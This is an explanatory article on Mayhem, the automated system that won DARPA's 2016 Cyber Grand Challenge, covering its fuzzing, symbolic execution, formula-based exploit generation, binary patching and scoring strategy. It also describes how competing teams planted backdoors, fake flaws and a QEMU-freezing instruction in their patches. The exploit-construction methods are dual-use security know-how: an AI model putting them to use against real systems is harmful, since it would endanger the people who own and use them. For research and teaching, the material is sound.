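# Mayhem, the machine that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge

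## What is Mayhem, and what did the contest ask of it?

Mayhem is an automated system that finds security flaws in compiled programs, proves them with working attacks and writes patches for them. ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, entered it in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for machines. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the contest in 2013. Seven machines played the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the final lasted almost ten hours and Mayhem won the $2 million first prize.

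DARPA called each contestant a "cyber reasoning system", a machine that finds, proves and patches software flaws without human help. At the time, people did most of this work by hand. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) described it as an artisan's trade in which skilled analysts often spent weeks or months on one problem.

### A university tool and a contest machine

Two systems have been called Mayhem. The first is a research tool from Carnegie Mellon, which Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues presented in 2012 in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. It produced a working attack for every bug it reported. The second is the much larger machine that competed in the 2016 contest. According to ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, the team spent thousands of hours over two years extending the first system, much of that time on its core. Ned Williamson,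 who worked on turning the core's output into usable attacks, told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that within the team "Mayhem" could mean either the core alone or the whole system.

The systems called Mayhem have more people in common than software. David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, led the research there. In an essay for ForAllSecure, he wrote that it began in 2003, when he was a graduate student. Thanassis Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert were students in his group. According to *The Story of Mayhem* (Mastilak, 2021), they picked the name in 2011 because they wanted one for a system that "breaks" programs. Part of the inspiration was "chaos engineering", Netflix's practice of disturbing its own systems to see whether they cope.

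Brumley, Avgerinos and Rebert founded ForAllSecure in 2012. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software*, a team of eight, including the founders, built the contest machine. Rebert was the team's captain. The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security, and Bugcrowd, a crowdsourced security firm, announced on 4 November 2025 that it had bought the company (Bugcrowd, 2025).

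Beyond the contest, Brumley wanted everyone to be able to properly check a program's security. He complained in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking* that only the program's developer could do so. His aim is a large part of why Mayhem works on binaries.

### Guessing an input and solving for one

A binary is a program compiled into the machine instructions that a processor runs, without its source code. Compilation discards most of what makes a program readable to people, such as variable names. Developers often keep the source code to themselves, but anyone who has the software has the binary.

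An exploit is an input that uses a flaw to make a program do something its programmers never intended, such as giving an attacker control of the computer or leaking a secret. To find an exploit, a machine first needs inputs that reach the flawed code. Mayhem had two ways of producing them.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and keeping those that crash it or reach new code. Symbolic execution means running the program on variables instead of fixed inputs to compute which inputs make it follow a given path. Tyler Nighswander, an engineer on the team, showed the difference in a talk with a toy program that takes two inputs and prints a message only if one is 42 and the other is 31337.

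Suppose each input is a 32-bit number, with about 4.3 billion possible values. A blind guess gets both right once in 2^64 tries, or about 18 billion billion. At a thousand runs a second, the average wait is more than 500 million years.

A good fuzzer is faster because it keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them further. If the toy program tests for 42 first, the fuzzer can keep an input that passes and then guess only the second number. The average wait falls to about 50 days for each number. Guessing is still a bad way to find these two constants, because both are written in the program's own instructions.

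Symbolic execution goes about it differently. Call the inputs x and y. At the first test the program can go either way, so the symbolic executor follows both branches and records what must hold on each: x = 42 on one, x ≠ 42 on the other. The x = 42 branch then reaches the test on y and splits again. The program has three paths in all, and each has a path predicate, the formula that an input must satisfy to make the program follow that path:

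| Path predicate | Result |
| --- | --- |
| x ≠ 42 | no message |
| x = 42 and y ≠ 31337 | no message |
| x = 42 and y = 31337 | message |

The executor passes the last formula to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula or shows that none exist. Here the two equations already state the values, so the solver immediately returns 42 and 31337. Real programs may add, shift and copy their input many times before testing it, which makes the formulas much longer, but the procedure is the same.

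Symbolic execution works with formulas, which is far slower than running the program, and every further test on the input can double the number of paths. Williamson summarized the two methods by saying that fuzzing guesses quickly while symbolic execution solves the equation, and the contest machine used both.

### Seven machines behind an air gap

DARPA modelled the contest on capture the flag, a game played by hackers. Each player runs a server with copies of the same flawed programs, and must protect their own copies while attacking everyone else's. Mike Walker, the DARPA manager who launched the challenge, had played and organised such games.

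Over 100 teams entered. The qualifier began at noon on 3 June 2015, when each machine received 131 programs and had 24 hours to return patched versions, along with inputs that crashed the originals. Seven teams went through. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a machine built by the security company Trail of Bits, which came ninth and missed the final even though it found flaws in 65 of the programs and rewrote 94. DARPA gave each finalist $750,000, and they had about a year to prepare.

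DARPA enforced the ban on human help by physically isolating the machines. Under its *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016), officials removed every wireless device from the area around the machines and unplugged every cable that crossed its boundary. No digital media could go in, but a robot arm carried data out on discs so the teams could watch their machines play. Each round took about 270 seconds, followed by a short break, and the machines played the plan's maximum of 96 rounds.

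The challenge programs were written for the contest, each with one or more flaws, and the machines received them only as binaries. The final used 82 of them. Referees added and retired programs along the way, and fuzyll (2016), a security analyst who worked through the published data, found 15 in play in most rounds.

The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down system that DARPA built on Linux. A program uses system calls to get services from its operating system, and Linux has more than three hundred of them. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) lists seven for DECREE: end the program, obtain memory, release memory, wait for data, get random bytes, receive data and send data. DECREE had no files to read or write, and each new connection got a fresh copy of the program.

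Having only seven system calls helped the contestants, since a machine that simulates a program has to model every call the program can make. But DECREE also made more work for them. Nighswander told Vamosi that no existing tool ran on it without changes, so no team could win with off-the-shelf software. Williamson thought DARPA wanted to test the quality of each machine's search rather than its ability to handle the quirks of Linux. The contest was somewhat less realistic as a result, because the challenge programs were much smaller than most real network services.

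### What counted as an attack

In the qualifier, a crash was enough to prove a vulnerability. Many crashes are useless to an attacker, so DARPA set a stricter standard for the final and accepted two kinds of proof of vulnerability. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Naval Postgraduate School, explained both kinds in *House Rules* (2018).

A Type 1 proof had to crash the program with one agreed value in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and another in a general-purpose register. The attacking machine agreed both values with the referee beforehand. A machine that can do this can control what the program does next, so the proof stood in for running an attacker's code. A Type 2 proof had to extract four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data in the program's memory. This stood in for stealing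 something like a password or a key. The data changed every time the program started, so a machine could not reuse what it had leaked before.

Each machine aimed its proofs at particular rivals. It could try up to ten times a round against each of a rival's services, without a penalty for failed attempts.

When a machine submitted a patched program, the referee gave all six opponents access to that program, and they could search it for remaining flaws or copy the patch. DARPA called this consensus evaluation. Rebert thought its purpose was to rule out security through obscurity, where a weak patch holds up only because nobody has looked at it.

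### How the final scored a program

In every round, each program earned a machine

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

and the final score was the sum over all programs and all rounds. DARPA published the three-part product in March 2014, and Price and colleagues describe the same rule. The factor of 100 is a matter of display: the contest software reported a score of 4 as 400.

Availability, scored from 0 to 1, measured whether a patched program still worked. The referee sent it a large set of test requests, which DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament* calls polls, and compared its speed and size with the original's. The score was the lower of two figures, one for retained functions and one for performance. A patched program could use up to 5% more time or memory, and its file could grow by 20%, before the performance figure began to drop. Beyond those limits,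 the figure dropped faster than the overhead grew. Price and colleagues cut the time and memory allowance from the qualifier's 10% to 5% to match what industry already asked of security products.

The security score was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the machine's copy during the round, and 1 if one or more did. The evaluation score, which rewarded attacks, started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals whose copy the machine successfully attacked, up to 2.

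| What happens to one program in one round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect play: works fully, resists attack, beats all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Resists attack, beats three of six rivals | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Beats all six rivals, but a rival exploits it too | 1 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Idle machine, nobody exploits it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
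| Idle machine, a rival exploits it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| A new patch is going in | 0 | any | any | 0 |

The last row is there because deploying a patch took the service down. If a machine submitted a patch in round 10, the program was offline for all of round 11, while opponents studied the new version, and it came back in round 12. Since the rule multiplies its terms, the zero for availability meant the machine also scored nothing in round 11 for attacking rivals through the same program. Price and colleagues meant the penalty to reflect the real harm of downtime, and to stop machines from defending themselves by constantly replacing programs.

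An idle machine did much better under these rules than it would have in the qualifier. In the qualifier, DARPA tested every submission with attacks written by the programs' own authors, and a machine that returned a program unchanged got no points for it. Price and colleagues dropped those attacks for the final because they thought the attacks were unlikely to work once the machines had begun replacing the programs. That left only attacks by rivals, so a machine lost no points for a flaw that no rival managed to exploit. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, concluded that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, it could be better for Mayhem to keep running the original program, bug included.

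## How did Mayhem find flaws and prove that they were exploitable?

Mayhem's proofs use an idea from AEG (automatic exploit generation), an earlier Carnegie Mellon tool that worked from source code. AEG described a successful attack as a formula and used a solver to find an input that satisfied it. Much of the later research was about how to reach the flawed code.

### An exploit as the solution to a formula

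When one function calls another, the processor stores a return address in memory, near the called function's variables. This address marks where to resume when the called function finishes. If that function copies an input into a buffer, a fixed-size region of memory, without checking the input's length, a long input can run past the end of the buffer and overwrite the return address. Whoever wrote the input then controls what the processor executes next.

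Symbolic execution tracks values as expressions in the input, and an overwritten return address is one more such value. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, could therefore define an exploit as an input x that makes two formulas true together:

bug(x) ∧ exploit(x)

The path predicate describes a path on which the program breaks a safety rule, for instance by writing outside a buffer. The exploit predicate requires that the return address point to the attacker's code and that the code be in memory at that address. Any solution that satisfies both predicates is an exploit by construction. If the solver finds none, AEG looks for another bug.

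Heelan's *PhD Thesis* describes combining the same two kinds of formula in 2009. That work started from inputs that crashed a program, whereas AEG also had to find the bugs.

AEG searched for bugs in the source code, but it needed the compiled program to tell whether it could exploit them. Copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer is a mistake, for example, but a compiler may well reserve 16 bytes for that buffer, in which case the extra two do no harm. So AEG ran the compiled program on a crashing input to see how its memory was laid out, and used that layout to build the exploit predicate. It then ran the finished exploit to check that it opened a shell, a command line from which an attacker can run other programs.

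The search took the most computation. In a loop that copies a string of up to 42 bytes, the string might end at any byte, so ordinary symbolic execution splits at each one and ends up with 42 paths, though only the long strings can overflow anything. Avgerinos and colleagues' remedy, preconditioned symbolic execution, adds a condition to the path predicate before the program starts. If the condition is that the string has its maximum length, every branch on which it ends early contradicts the predicate, and one path through the loop remains. A precondition can also fix the first few bytes of the input, or all of them. Stricter preconditions reduce the search but may exclude inputs that would have worked.

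AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for previously unknown flaws, in an average of just under two minutes each. KLEE, the symbolic executor that AEG was built on, found only one of the bugs by itself. But the team had picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the test shows that AEG could exploit familiar kinds of flaws but gives little indication of how often it would succeed on a program chosen at random.

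### Doing without the source code

The first Mayhem, from 2012, needed only the binary. This made it slower, because it had no separate buffers to reason about, only registers and one large memory. When Cha and colleagues ran it on programs that AEG had already exploited, it took 3.4 times as long as AEG on average.

Mayhem saved time by simulating as little as possible. One process ran the binary directly on the processor and tracked which data came from the input. It sent only the blocks of instructions that used such data to a second process, which executed them symbolically. In the Linux programs the team measured, more than 95% of instructions never used data from the input, and skipping them made the analysis about eight times faster.

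The paper's first main advance concerned memory. Some earlier symbolic executors followed one path at a time and restarted the program for each new path, repeating the same work. Others split in two at every branch and kept all the copies in memory until memory ran out. Mayhem's hybrid symbolic execution also split at branches, but when it reached a cap on memory or on the number of live paths, it saved checkpoints instead.

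A checkpoint held the path predicate and the other symbolic results, but not the program's actual memory, and averaged only 30 kilobytes. To resume, Mayhem solved the saved predicate for one input and ran the program on it at normal speed to the point where it had stopped. It then continued symbolically without rebuilding any formulas. In an hour-long test on a Windows program, the hybrid was ten times faster than following one path at a time.

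The second advance dealt with memory reads whose address depends on the input. Programs often convert text to lower case with a table of 256 entries, where entry n holds the lower-case form of character n. If n comes from the input, the program might read any of the 256 entries. Mayhem's first version fixed n at one possible value. That kept the formulas short but often made them impossible to satisfy, because the attacker's bytes had to come out of the conversion intact and the solver could no longer choose them.

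The new version, which the team called an index-based memory model, first worked out which addresses the read could reach. It did this by binary search, querying the solver about whether the address could lie in the lower half of the possible range, then halving again. It copied only that part of memory into the formula, and merged neighbouring entries wherever their values lay on a straight line. The lower-case table follows a simple rule:

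lower(n) = n + 32 if n is a capital letter (65 to 90), and n otherwise

The capitals form one line, and the characters below and above them form two more, so 256 entries shrink to 3. In a test on a small web server, merging entries this way cut the time to find the flaw from 425 seconds to 192. Mayhem still used a single fixed address for every write, and for any read that could reach 1,024 or more addresses.

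### What the 2012 tests covered

Cha and colleagues demonstrated exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows. Two of the Linux programs had previously unreported flaws. The quickest exploit took 2 seconds and the slowest almost 4 hours. Mayhem needed the new memory model to exploit 12 of the 29 programs (41%), including all seven on Windows.

How much Mayhem knew at the start matters as much as the total. Both papers list the precondition for each exploit:

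| Starting information | AEG (16 exploits) | Mayhem (29 exploits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Length of the input | 6 | 14 |
| Known prefix or partial format | 5 | 5 |
| A complete input, in Mayhem's case one that crashed the program | 1 | 10 |

In the ten cases in the last row, Mayhem turned a known crash into an exploit, which is useful but a smaller job than finding the flaw. Six of the seven Windows exploits were of this kind. The team also took six programs that needed a crashing input and gave Mayhem less and less of that input. Most had a sharp threshold, where removing a single character could make Mayhem miss the flaw within the time limit.

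Mayhem modelled only about 30 Linux system calls and 12 Windows library calls, and it could not analyse programs whose threads interact. It handled only two classes of attack: overwriting an instruction pointer, and supplying input that a program mistakenly uses as formatting instructions for its output. It also did not try to bypass two standard defences, one that shuffles the layout of memory and one that stops the processor from executing data. Heelan later wrote that the formula-based approach works on poorly protected targets, such as some internet-connected devices, but is not a reasonable way to exploit real-world software in general.

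*Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article by the Carnegie Mellon team, describes a small experiment that better shows how Mayhem did on bugs nobody had selected for it. The team ran a crude fuzzing script for 13 minutes on 1,168 programs from a standard Linux installation and found 52 distinct bugs. Five of them let an attacker take control, according to manual analysis, and Mayhem produced exploits for four. On the fifth, a single redundant condition in the formula overwhelmed the solver. With that condition removed, Mayhem generated the exploit in less than five seconds.

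Mayhem was good at judging crashes once it had found them. According to the article, getting the symbolic executor to the buggy code is a current bottleneck, and large programs with deeply buried bugs, such as web browsers, are beyond Mayhem's reach.

### Merging paths instead of counting them

Part of that bottleneck is the number of paths. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a seven-line program that counts the letter B in a 100-character input and fails if the count is exactly 75. Each character is either a B or not, so the program has 2^100 paths, and about one in four million of them reaches the bug. Mayhem and three other symbolic executors failed to find the bug in an hour.

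Their technique, veritesting, covers both sides of a branch in one formula instead of splitting into separate paths. At each branch, the symbolic executor scans ahead for code that is easy to summarise, with no system calls or jumps to unknown places, and encodes the two sides with an if-then-else term. In the example, each character adds 1 to the count if it is a B and 0 otherwise, so finding the bug means solving a single equation in which the hundred terms add up to 75. Veritesting found it in 47 seconds. Where the code is hard to summarise, the executor goes back to following separate paths.

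Veritesting makes the formulas harder to solve. The team tested MergePoint, a system built on Mayhem, on 1,023 Linux programs, and veritesting raised the solver's share of the running time from 19% to 63%. MergePoint found 148 bugs with veritesting and 76 without it, although the 148 did not include 13 of those 76. With veritesting, it reached more code in 446 programs and less in 206.

### How many bugs did Mayhem find in Debian?

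The team also ran its tools on nearly every program in Debian, a free version of Linux. The published totals differ:

| Account | Programs | Bugs | Exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebert, June 2013 | about 23,000 | about 1,200 reports | "a couple" |
| Avgerinos and colleagues, 2014 | 33,248 | 11,687 | 152 |
| *Automatic Exploit Generation*, 2014 | not given | more than 13,000 | more than 150 |
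| Brumley, 2018 | 37,391 | 13,875 | 250 |

These counts seem to come from different stages of one project. Rebert's *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security* (2013) covered a single Debian release. The veritesting paper added a second release and described MergePoint as still running daily. Brumley's totals are probably a later count, though he does not explain the difference.

His costs of 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit seem to come from the earlier count. The veritesting paper also estimates that the work would have cost 28 cents per bug on rented computers, and at that price 11,687 bugs come to about $21 for each of 152 exploits. His own totals would give a cost nearer $16 per exploit. He also writes that three years of processor time amounted to five minutes per program, but divided among 37,391 programs it is about 42 minutes each.

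The team counted two crashes as one bug if the program had reached them through the same chain of function calls. Reid points out in notes on the veritesting paper that this way of sorting crashes is inexact, so both the number of bugs and the cost per bug are approximate.

Rebert (2013) confirmed in a follow-up message that most of the crashes had no security implications. A crash usually matters to an attacker only if the program runs with special privileges or opens files from strangers. Even in Brumley's count, fewer than 2% of the bugs led to a shell.

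MergePoint's search was shallow. It used the same settings for every program, mostly with inputs of a few dozen bytes, and spent less than 15 minutes on each program in each experiment. In more than 9,000 of the 33,248 programs, it never reached a branch that depended on the input, so it had nothing to explore. Still, by the time of the 2014 paper, the team had reported 1,043 crashes to Debian, developers had fixed 162 bugs, and nobody had marked a report as impossible to reproduce.

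### Fuzzing and solving together

For the contest, the team combined methods instead of looking for one best technique. Brumley wrote that they learned to do this while preparing, and that academics, himself included, had favoured symbolic execution partly because it made for good papers.

In the 2016 machine, fuzzers and the symbolic executor worked on the same challenge program at the same time and exchanged inputs through a shared database. The fuzzers stored inputs that reached new code. The symbolic executor could then follow a stored input's path to a branch and solve for a new input that would take the other direction. The new input went back into the database, and the fuzzers varied it thousands of times.

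The solver and the fuzzer made up for each other's weaknesses. The solver handled checks for one particular number, like those in Nighswander's toy program. The code behind such a check may be long and have too many paths to solve one by one, so a fuzzer's speed matters more there.

When Mayhem found a crash, it fuzzed the crashing input further before trying to generate an exploit, a step that Brumley calls crash exploration. He reasoned that a crashed program is already in a state its programmers did not expect, so another bug is likely to be close by. AEG had similarly prioritized paths on which it had already found a harmless mistake. The extra step mattered in the final, where a slightly different input might turn a worthless crash into one that gives the attacker control.

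The last step was to prove control. For a Type 1 proof, the exploit predicate is simpler than it was in 2012, because it covers only the two agreed register values and doesn't require placing the attacker's code in memory. Type 2 proofs, which leak secret data, were newer, as Cha and colleagues had left that kind of attack for future work.

Other contestants also combined the two methods. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* describes how the team behind Xandra, a rival machine in the final, supplemented AFL, a public fuzzer, with its own symbolic executor.

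By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33%. The count credits whichever method produced the final input, and Brumley warns that this hides much of what symbolic execution did. Often the symbolic executor reached a promising part of the program, and a fuzzer starting from there found the bug. Trail of Bits recorded the history of each crash in its own machine and saw the same pattern. A typical crash began with recorded network traffic that passed through a fuzzer, a symbolic executor, and a fuzzer again, so a count like Brumley's would credit it to fuzzing alone.

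The symbolic executor could start from inputs the fuzzers had found, so its 33% isn't due to symbolic execution alone either. Switching off each method in turn and counting the bugs still found would measure their contributions better. Brumley gives no such figures, but he says that running the two methods in a loop found far more bugs than any single technique did alone.

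## How did Mayhem build patches and decide when to deploy them?

A flaw that Mayhem could use against its rivals was also in its own copy of the program, and Mayhem had to change the binary to remove it. Binaries are harder to change than source code because their instructions refer to each other and to data by address, so moving one can break others. When a programmer adds a line to source code, the compiler rearranges everything around it.

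### Three ways to change a binary

In his talk, Nighswander compared three ways to patch a program. One is to redirect the program to new code. The patcher overwrites an instruction with a jump to added space, where it puts a safety check, the instruction it overwrote and a jump back. Everything else stays at its old address, so little can go wrong. But the program makes two extra jumps every time it passes that point, and the added space takes up memory.

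The patcher can also rewrite the faulty instructions in place. This adds no jumps and no memory, but the new code has to fit in the old code's space. That is usually enough room to lower the limit on how many bytes the program reads, but not to add a new check.

The most ambitious way to patch a binary is to recompile it. The patcher turns the machine instructions back into a form that a compiler or assembler accepts, changes that form, and generates a new binary, which can run as fast as the original. But nothing in a binary marks whether a given number is an address or an ordinary value. If the patcher moves some code and guesses wrong about one such number, the program breaks.

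*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the same trade-off in a rival machine from the final. The machine, also called Mechanical Phish, converted programs to assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, and reassembled them. When that failed, it fell back on redirecting code, which was less likely to break the program but used more time and memory. The team doubts that reassembly would work well on large programs. The contest's programs were mostly small and needed no outside libraries.

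Mayhem had two methods of building patches. *Hacking Without Humans*, a set of student slides by 张, 曹 and colleagues (2018), calls them "full-function rewriting" and "injection multipatching". The slides summarise *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* by Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues (2018), which described the contest machine. The methods' names suggest that Mayhem could either recompile a whole function or redirect code to added space at several points in a program.

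### Seatbelts and repairs

Brumley divides Mayhem's defences into general hardening and patches for particular bugs. Mayhem could harden a program before finding any bugs in it. Brumley lists four kinds of hardening, which he compares to fitting seatbelts.

A stack canary is a secret value placed next to a function's return address. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, so the program can detect the overflow by checking the canary before the function returns. Control-flow integrity restricts the program to jumps that its own code could legitimately make. The other two defences shuffle the layout of memory and stop the processor from executing data. Both are standard, and the 2012 Mayhem did not try to bypass them in its own attacks.

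None of these removes the bug. A long input still overflows the buffer and crashes the program, but the attacker doesn't get control. That was enough in the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out that in the qualifier, a patch had to prevent the crash itself.

The drawback is that canary checks slow the program. A check runs at the end of every function it protects, whether or not the function has a flaw, while a patch for one bug takes extra time only when the program reaches that bug.

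Once Mayhem had an input that crashed the program, it could build such a patch by inserting a check at the faulty code. According to 张 and colleagues, the check tested a property that holds whenever the program runs correctly and fails when someone is exploiting it. For a 64-byte buffer, the property might be that the program never writes past the buffer's end. If the check failed, the program shut down safely before the attack could finish.

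A human developer would more likely reject the long input with an error message and carry on. Mayhem's patch shut the program down instead, so Mayhem didn't need to work out what the developer would have wanted. Each connection got a fresh copy of the program, so a shutdown mostly affected whoever had sent the bad input. Still, this is a modest repair, and ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* says a security expert would probably call it hardening.

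### Testing a patch without a specification

A patch that breaks the program reduces availability. Mayhem had no description of what each program was meant to do, so it used the original binary's behaviour as the standard.

The tests came from the search for bugs, in which fuzzers and the symbolic executor were already storing inputs that reached new code. The inputs that didn't crash the program showed how it normally behaved. Mayhem could run such an input on the original and patched versions, then compare their output, running time and memory use. Brumley says Mayhem began generating these regression tests as soon as a binary arrived, and one of his examples is a challenge program that DARPA based on SQL Slammer, a worm that spread through Microsoft's database software in 2003.

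Mayhem built several patched versions of a program. Some were only hardened, and others also had patches for particular bugs. Mayhem replayed the tests on each version and used the measurements to choose which to deploy.

These tests could only cover behaviour that the search had reached, and the referee had its own tests. According to GrammaTech, whoever wrote a challenge program also had to supply a generator that could produce millions of sample sessions. The machines could monitor this traffic, but replaying it was awkward. One practice program gave each user a random login code, so a recorded session contained an old code and failed at the login. GrammaTech's team wanted to use the recordings as starting points for fuzzing, so it had to write a tool that found such codes and replaced them with new ones.

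Performance was harder still to predict. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that DARPA did not say exactly how it measured overhead and kept the full penalty formula secret, so that nobody could game it in advance. Teams could see performance scores only in practice sessions with the referee's software, which began unannounced and lasted about 30 minutes, enough for five rounds. Every machine therefore had to guess to some extent how large a patch's performance penalty would be.

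### When is a patch worth a round offline?

Patching took a program offline for a round and might reduce its availability afterwards, while an unpatched program lost points only if a rival exploited it. A simplified calculation, which is not ForAllSecure's algorithm, shows how these losses compare.

Suppose a program has n rounds left, including the one it would spend offline. The patch would stop every attack and leave the program with availability a. Without the patch, the chance that some rival exploits the program is p in each round. In units of 100 points, the expected totals are

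with the patch: 2a(n − 1)

without it: n(2 − p)

The first total is zero for one round and 2a for each of the others. The second is an average of 2 − p per round, because the program earns 2 if nobody exploits it and 1 if somebody does. Patching pays when the first total is larger, which means

p > 2 − 2a(n − 1)/n

Points for attacking rivals through the same program would multiply both totals equally, so they don't affect the threshold. Here is how high p has to be in a few cases:

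| Rounds left (n) | No loss of availability (a = 1) | a = 0.9 | a = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

With ten rounds left, a patch that doesn't reduce availability is worth deploying if the risk of exploitation is above 20% a round. Nighswander's talk gives 0.7 as the availability of a program with 15% overhead, and a patch with that availability is worth deploying only if the risk is above 74%. If availability falls to 0.5, patching is never worthwhile, because the patched program scores no more than an unpatched one that somebody exploits every round.

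Whether a patch is worth deploying also depends on how many rounds are left. Round-by-round data compiled in *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) imply that a program stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. For a new program with 17 rounds to go, even a perfect patch is worth deploying only if the risk of exploitation is at least about 12%.

The least realistic assumption is that p stays constant. Once a rival has a working exploit, it can attack every round, so the risk may jump from almost nothing to near certainty. Rebert told Vamosi that the best strategy would be to see one round into the future. A machine that knew an attack was coming in round 10 could submit its patch in round 9. The program would then be offline in round 10, when it would have earned only 100 points anyway, and safe from round 11 on.

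A machine that waited until the first successful attack to patch would score only 100 points less than this, while patching a program that nobody was going to attack loses at least 200. Waiting would therefore have been a good policy if the machines had been able to confirm that an attack had succeeded. According to Rebert, the game reported when a machine's program had crashed, but not whether a rival had exploited it. An attack that leaks secret data may not cause a crash.

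### What Mayhem went by

Mayhem therefore had to estimate the risk. In his talk, Nighswander discusses Bayesian estimation, which starts with a rough probability and revises it after each new observation, but he presents it as "one of many approaches". According to the team's accounts, the machine that competed used a simpler method, weighing a set of warning signs against the drawbacks of the patch.

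One sign was how quickly Mayhem had found the flaw itself. Rebert's example is a bug found two seconds into the analysis, which Mayhem would patch because other machines would probably find it too. Speed was a better guide than the existence of a bug, because Mayhem found bugs in most programs. 张 and colleagues report that it crashed 67 of the final's 82 programs, while Rebert recalls that fewer than half of the programs were ever exploited. Patching every program it could crash would have taken many of them offline unnecessarily.

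A crash reported by the game was another sign, since it could mean a rival had found a bug and was trying to exploit it.

Mayhem weighed the threat against the patch's measured overhead. In ForAllSecure's *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley* (2019), Brumley says that Mayhem would not, for example, deploy a fix with 500% overhead for a flaw it rated unlikely to be exploited. He considers such decisions one of the reasons the machine did so well. The example fits the calculation above, though neither he nor Rebert gives the cut-offs that Mayhem used.

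### Crashes sent as decoys

The team expected some rivals to patch whenever one of their programs crashed, so when Mayhem had an input that crashed a program but couldn't turn it into an exploit, it sent the input anyway. A rival that took the crash for an attack might then take its program offline for a round to install a patch it didn't need. There was no penalty for failed attempts to exploit a program.

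Nighswander told Vamosi that Mayhem always sent something. If it had no exploit for a program, it would at least send a fake attack to generate traffic that might confuse the other machines.

Neither man says whether the trick ever worked on a rival. Mayhem was vulnerable to it too, because Mayhem also treated a reported crash as a reason to consider patching.

### Traps inside patches

The machines were allowed to copy each other's patches, but Brumley says in the 2019 interview that his team deliberately chose not to look at other teams' patches, partly because it had planned to put an attack in its own. The attack targeted QEMU, a widely used program that imitates a computer in software. A rival that ran one of Mayhem's patches in QEMU to study it would have lost control of its own system. DARPA clarified that the rules did not allow this, and the team removed the attack on the last day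 before the contest. By then it had not built anything to examine other teams' patches.

The suspicion was justified, because Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had put a back door in Mechanical Phish's patched programs so that they could easily exploit any team that reused one. They also added an instruction that made QEMU freeze, which ended up freezing the organisers' own display system during the final.

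Brumley's statement must be incomplete, however. Rubeus, another finalist, planted a fake flaw in many of its patched programs. The flaw was easy to exploit on a rival's test system, but the program checked what kind of processor it was running on and hid the flaw from the referee. Mayhem had no defence against this trap. 张 and colleagues, summarising an analysis by the contest's referees, report that the winner attacked the fake flaw repeatedly and never scored against a program that contained it. The fake flaw existed only in Rubeus's versions, so Mayhem must have searched at least some of those for bugs. Brumley had been asked whether Mayhem could judge a patch and decide to use it, so he probably meant that it didn't borrow patches.

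### The machine that patched everything

Rebert says that one team decided to patch every program and that this didn't work out well. He doesn't name the team, but the description fits Mechanical Phish, which came third.

Mechanical Phish's patches relied entirely on general hardening. For example, it encrypted return addresses and checked outgoing data for leaks. To offset the overhead, it also optimised the programs, many of which the compiler had left slower than necessary. Because the hardening was general, Mechanical Phish could have a patch ready for a program without first finding a flaw in it.

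Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had considered either deploying every patch as soon as its performance was acceptable or waiting until Mechanical Phish had its own exploit for the program. The second policy assumed that rivals were about equally good and would soon have an exploit too. Mayhem drew a similar inference from finding a bug quickly. A few hours before the start, they chose to patch everything, encouraged by how little their patches slowed the programs down.

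This approach did protect Mechanical Phish. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the team's longer account, rivals exploited fewer of its programs than of any other machine's. But most of the programs were in little danger, since even Mechanical Phish, the most successful attacker, exploited only 15 of the 82. Downtime also lowered its score early on. In fuzyll's data, Mechanical Phish earned 850 points in the third round, probably when the first batch of patches went in, while Mayhem earned 2,631.

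After the contest, another team recalculated its score under other patching policies. If it had waited to find its own exploit before patching, it would have scored 271,506 points instead of 254,452, which is more than Mayhem's winning score of 270,042. The gain of about 17,000 points is close to what a team would lose by taking each of the 82 programs offline for one round, at 200 points per program.

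The recalculation was made in hindsight and assumes that the other machines would have played the same way. The team notes that nobody knew beforehand how many programs would be exploited. The team also estimated that Mayhem would have earned 267,065 points if it had kept attacking but never patched, even if every exploit launched by any machine had worked against it from the time of launch. By that estimate, even well-timed patches would have added less than 2% to Mayhem's score.

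## Why did Mayhem win, and how good was it?

Mayhem won with 270,042 points over 96 rounds. Xandra came second with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish third with 254,452. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem's win the next morning but took until 7 August to verify third place.

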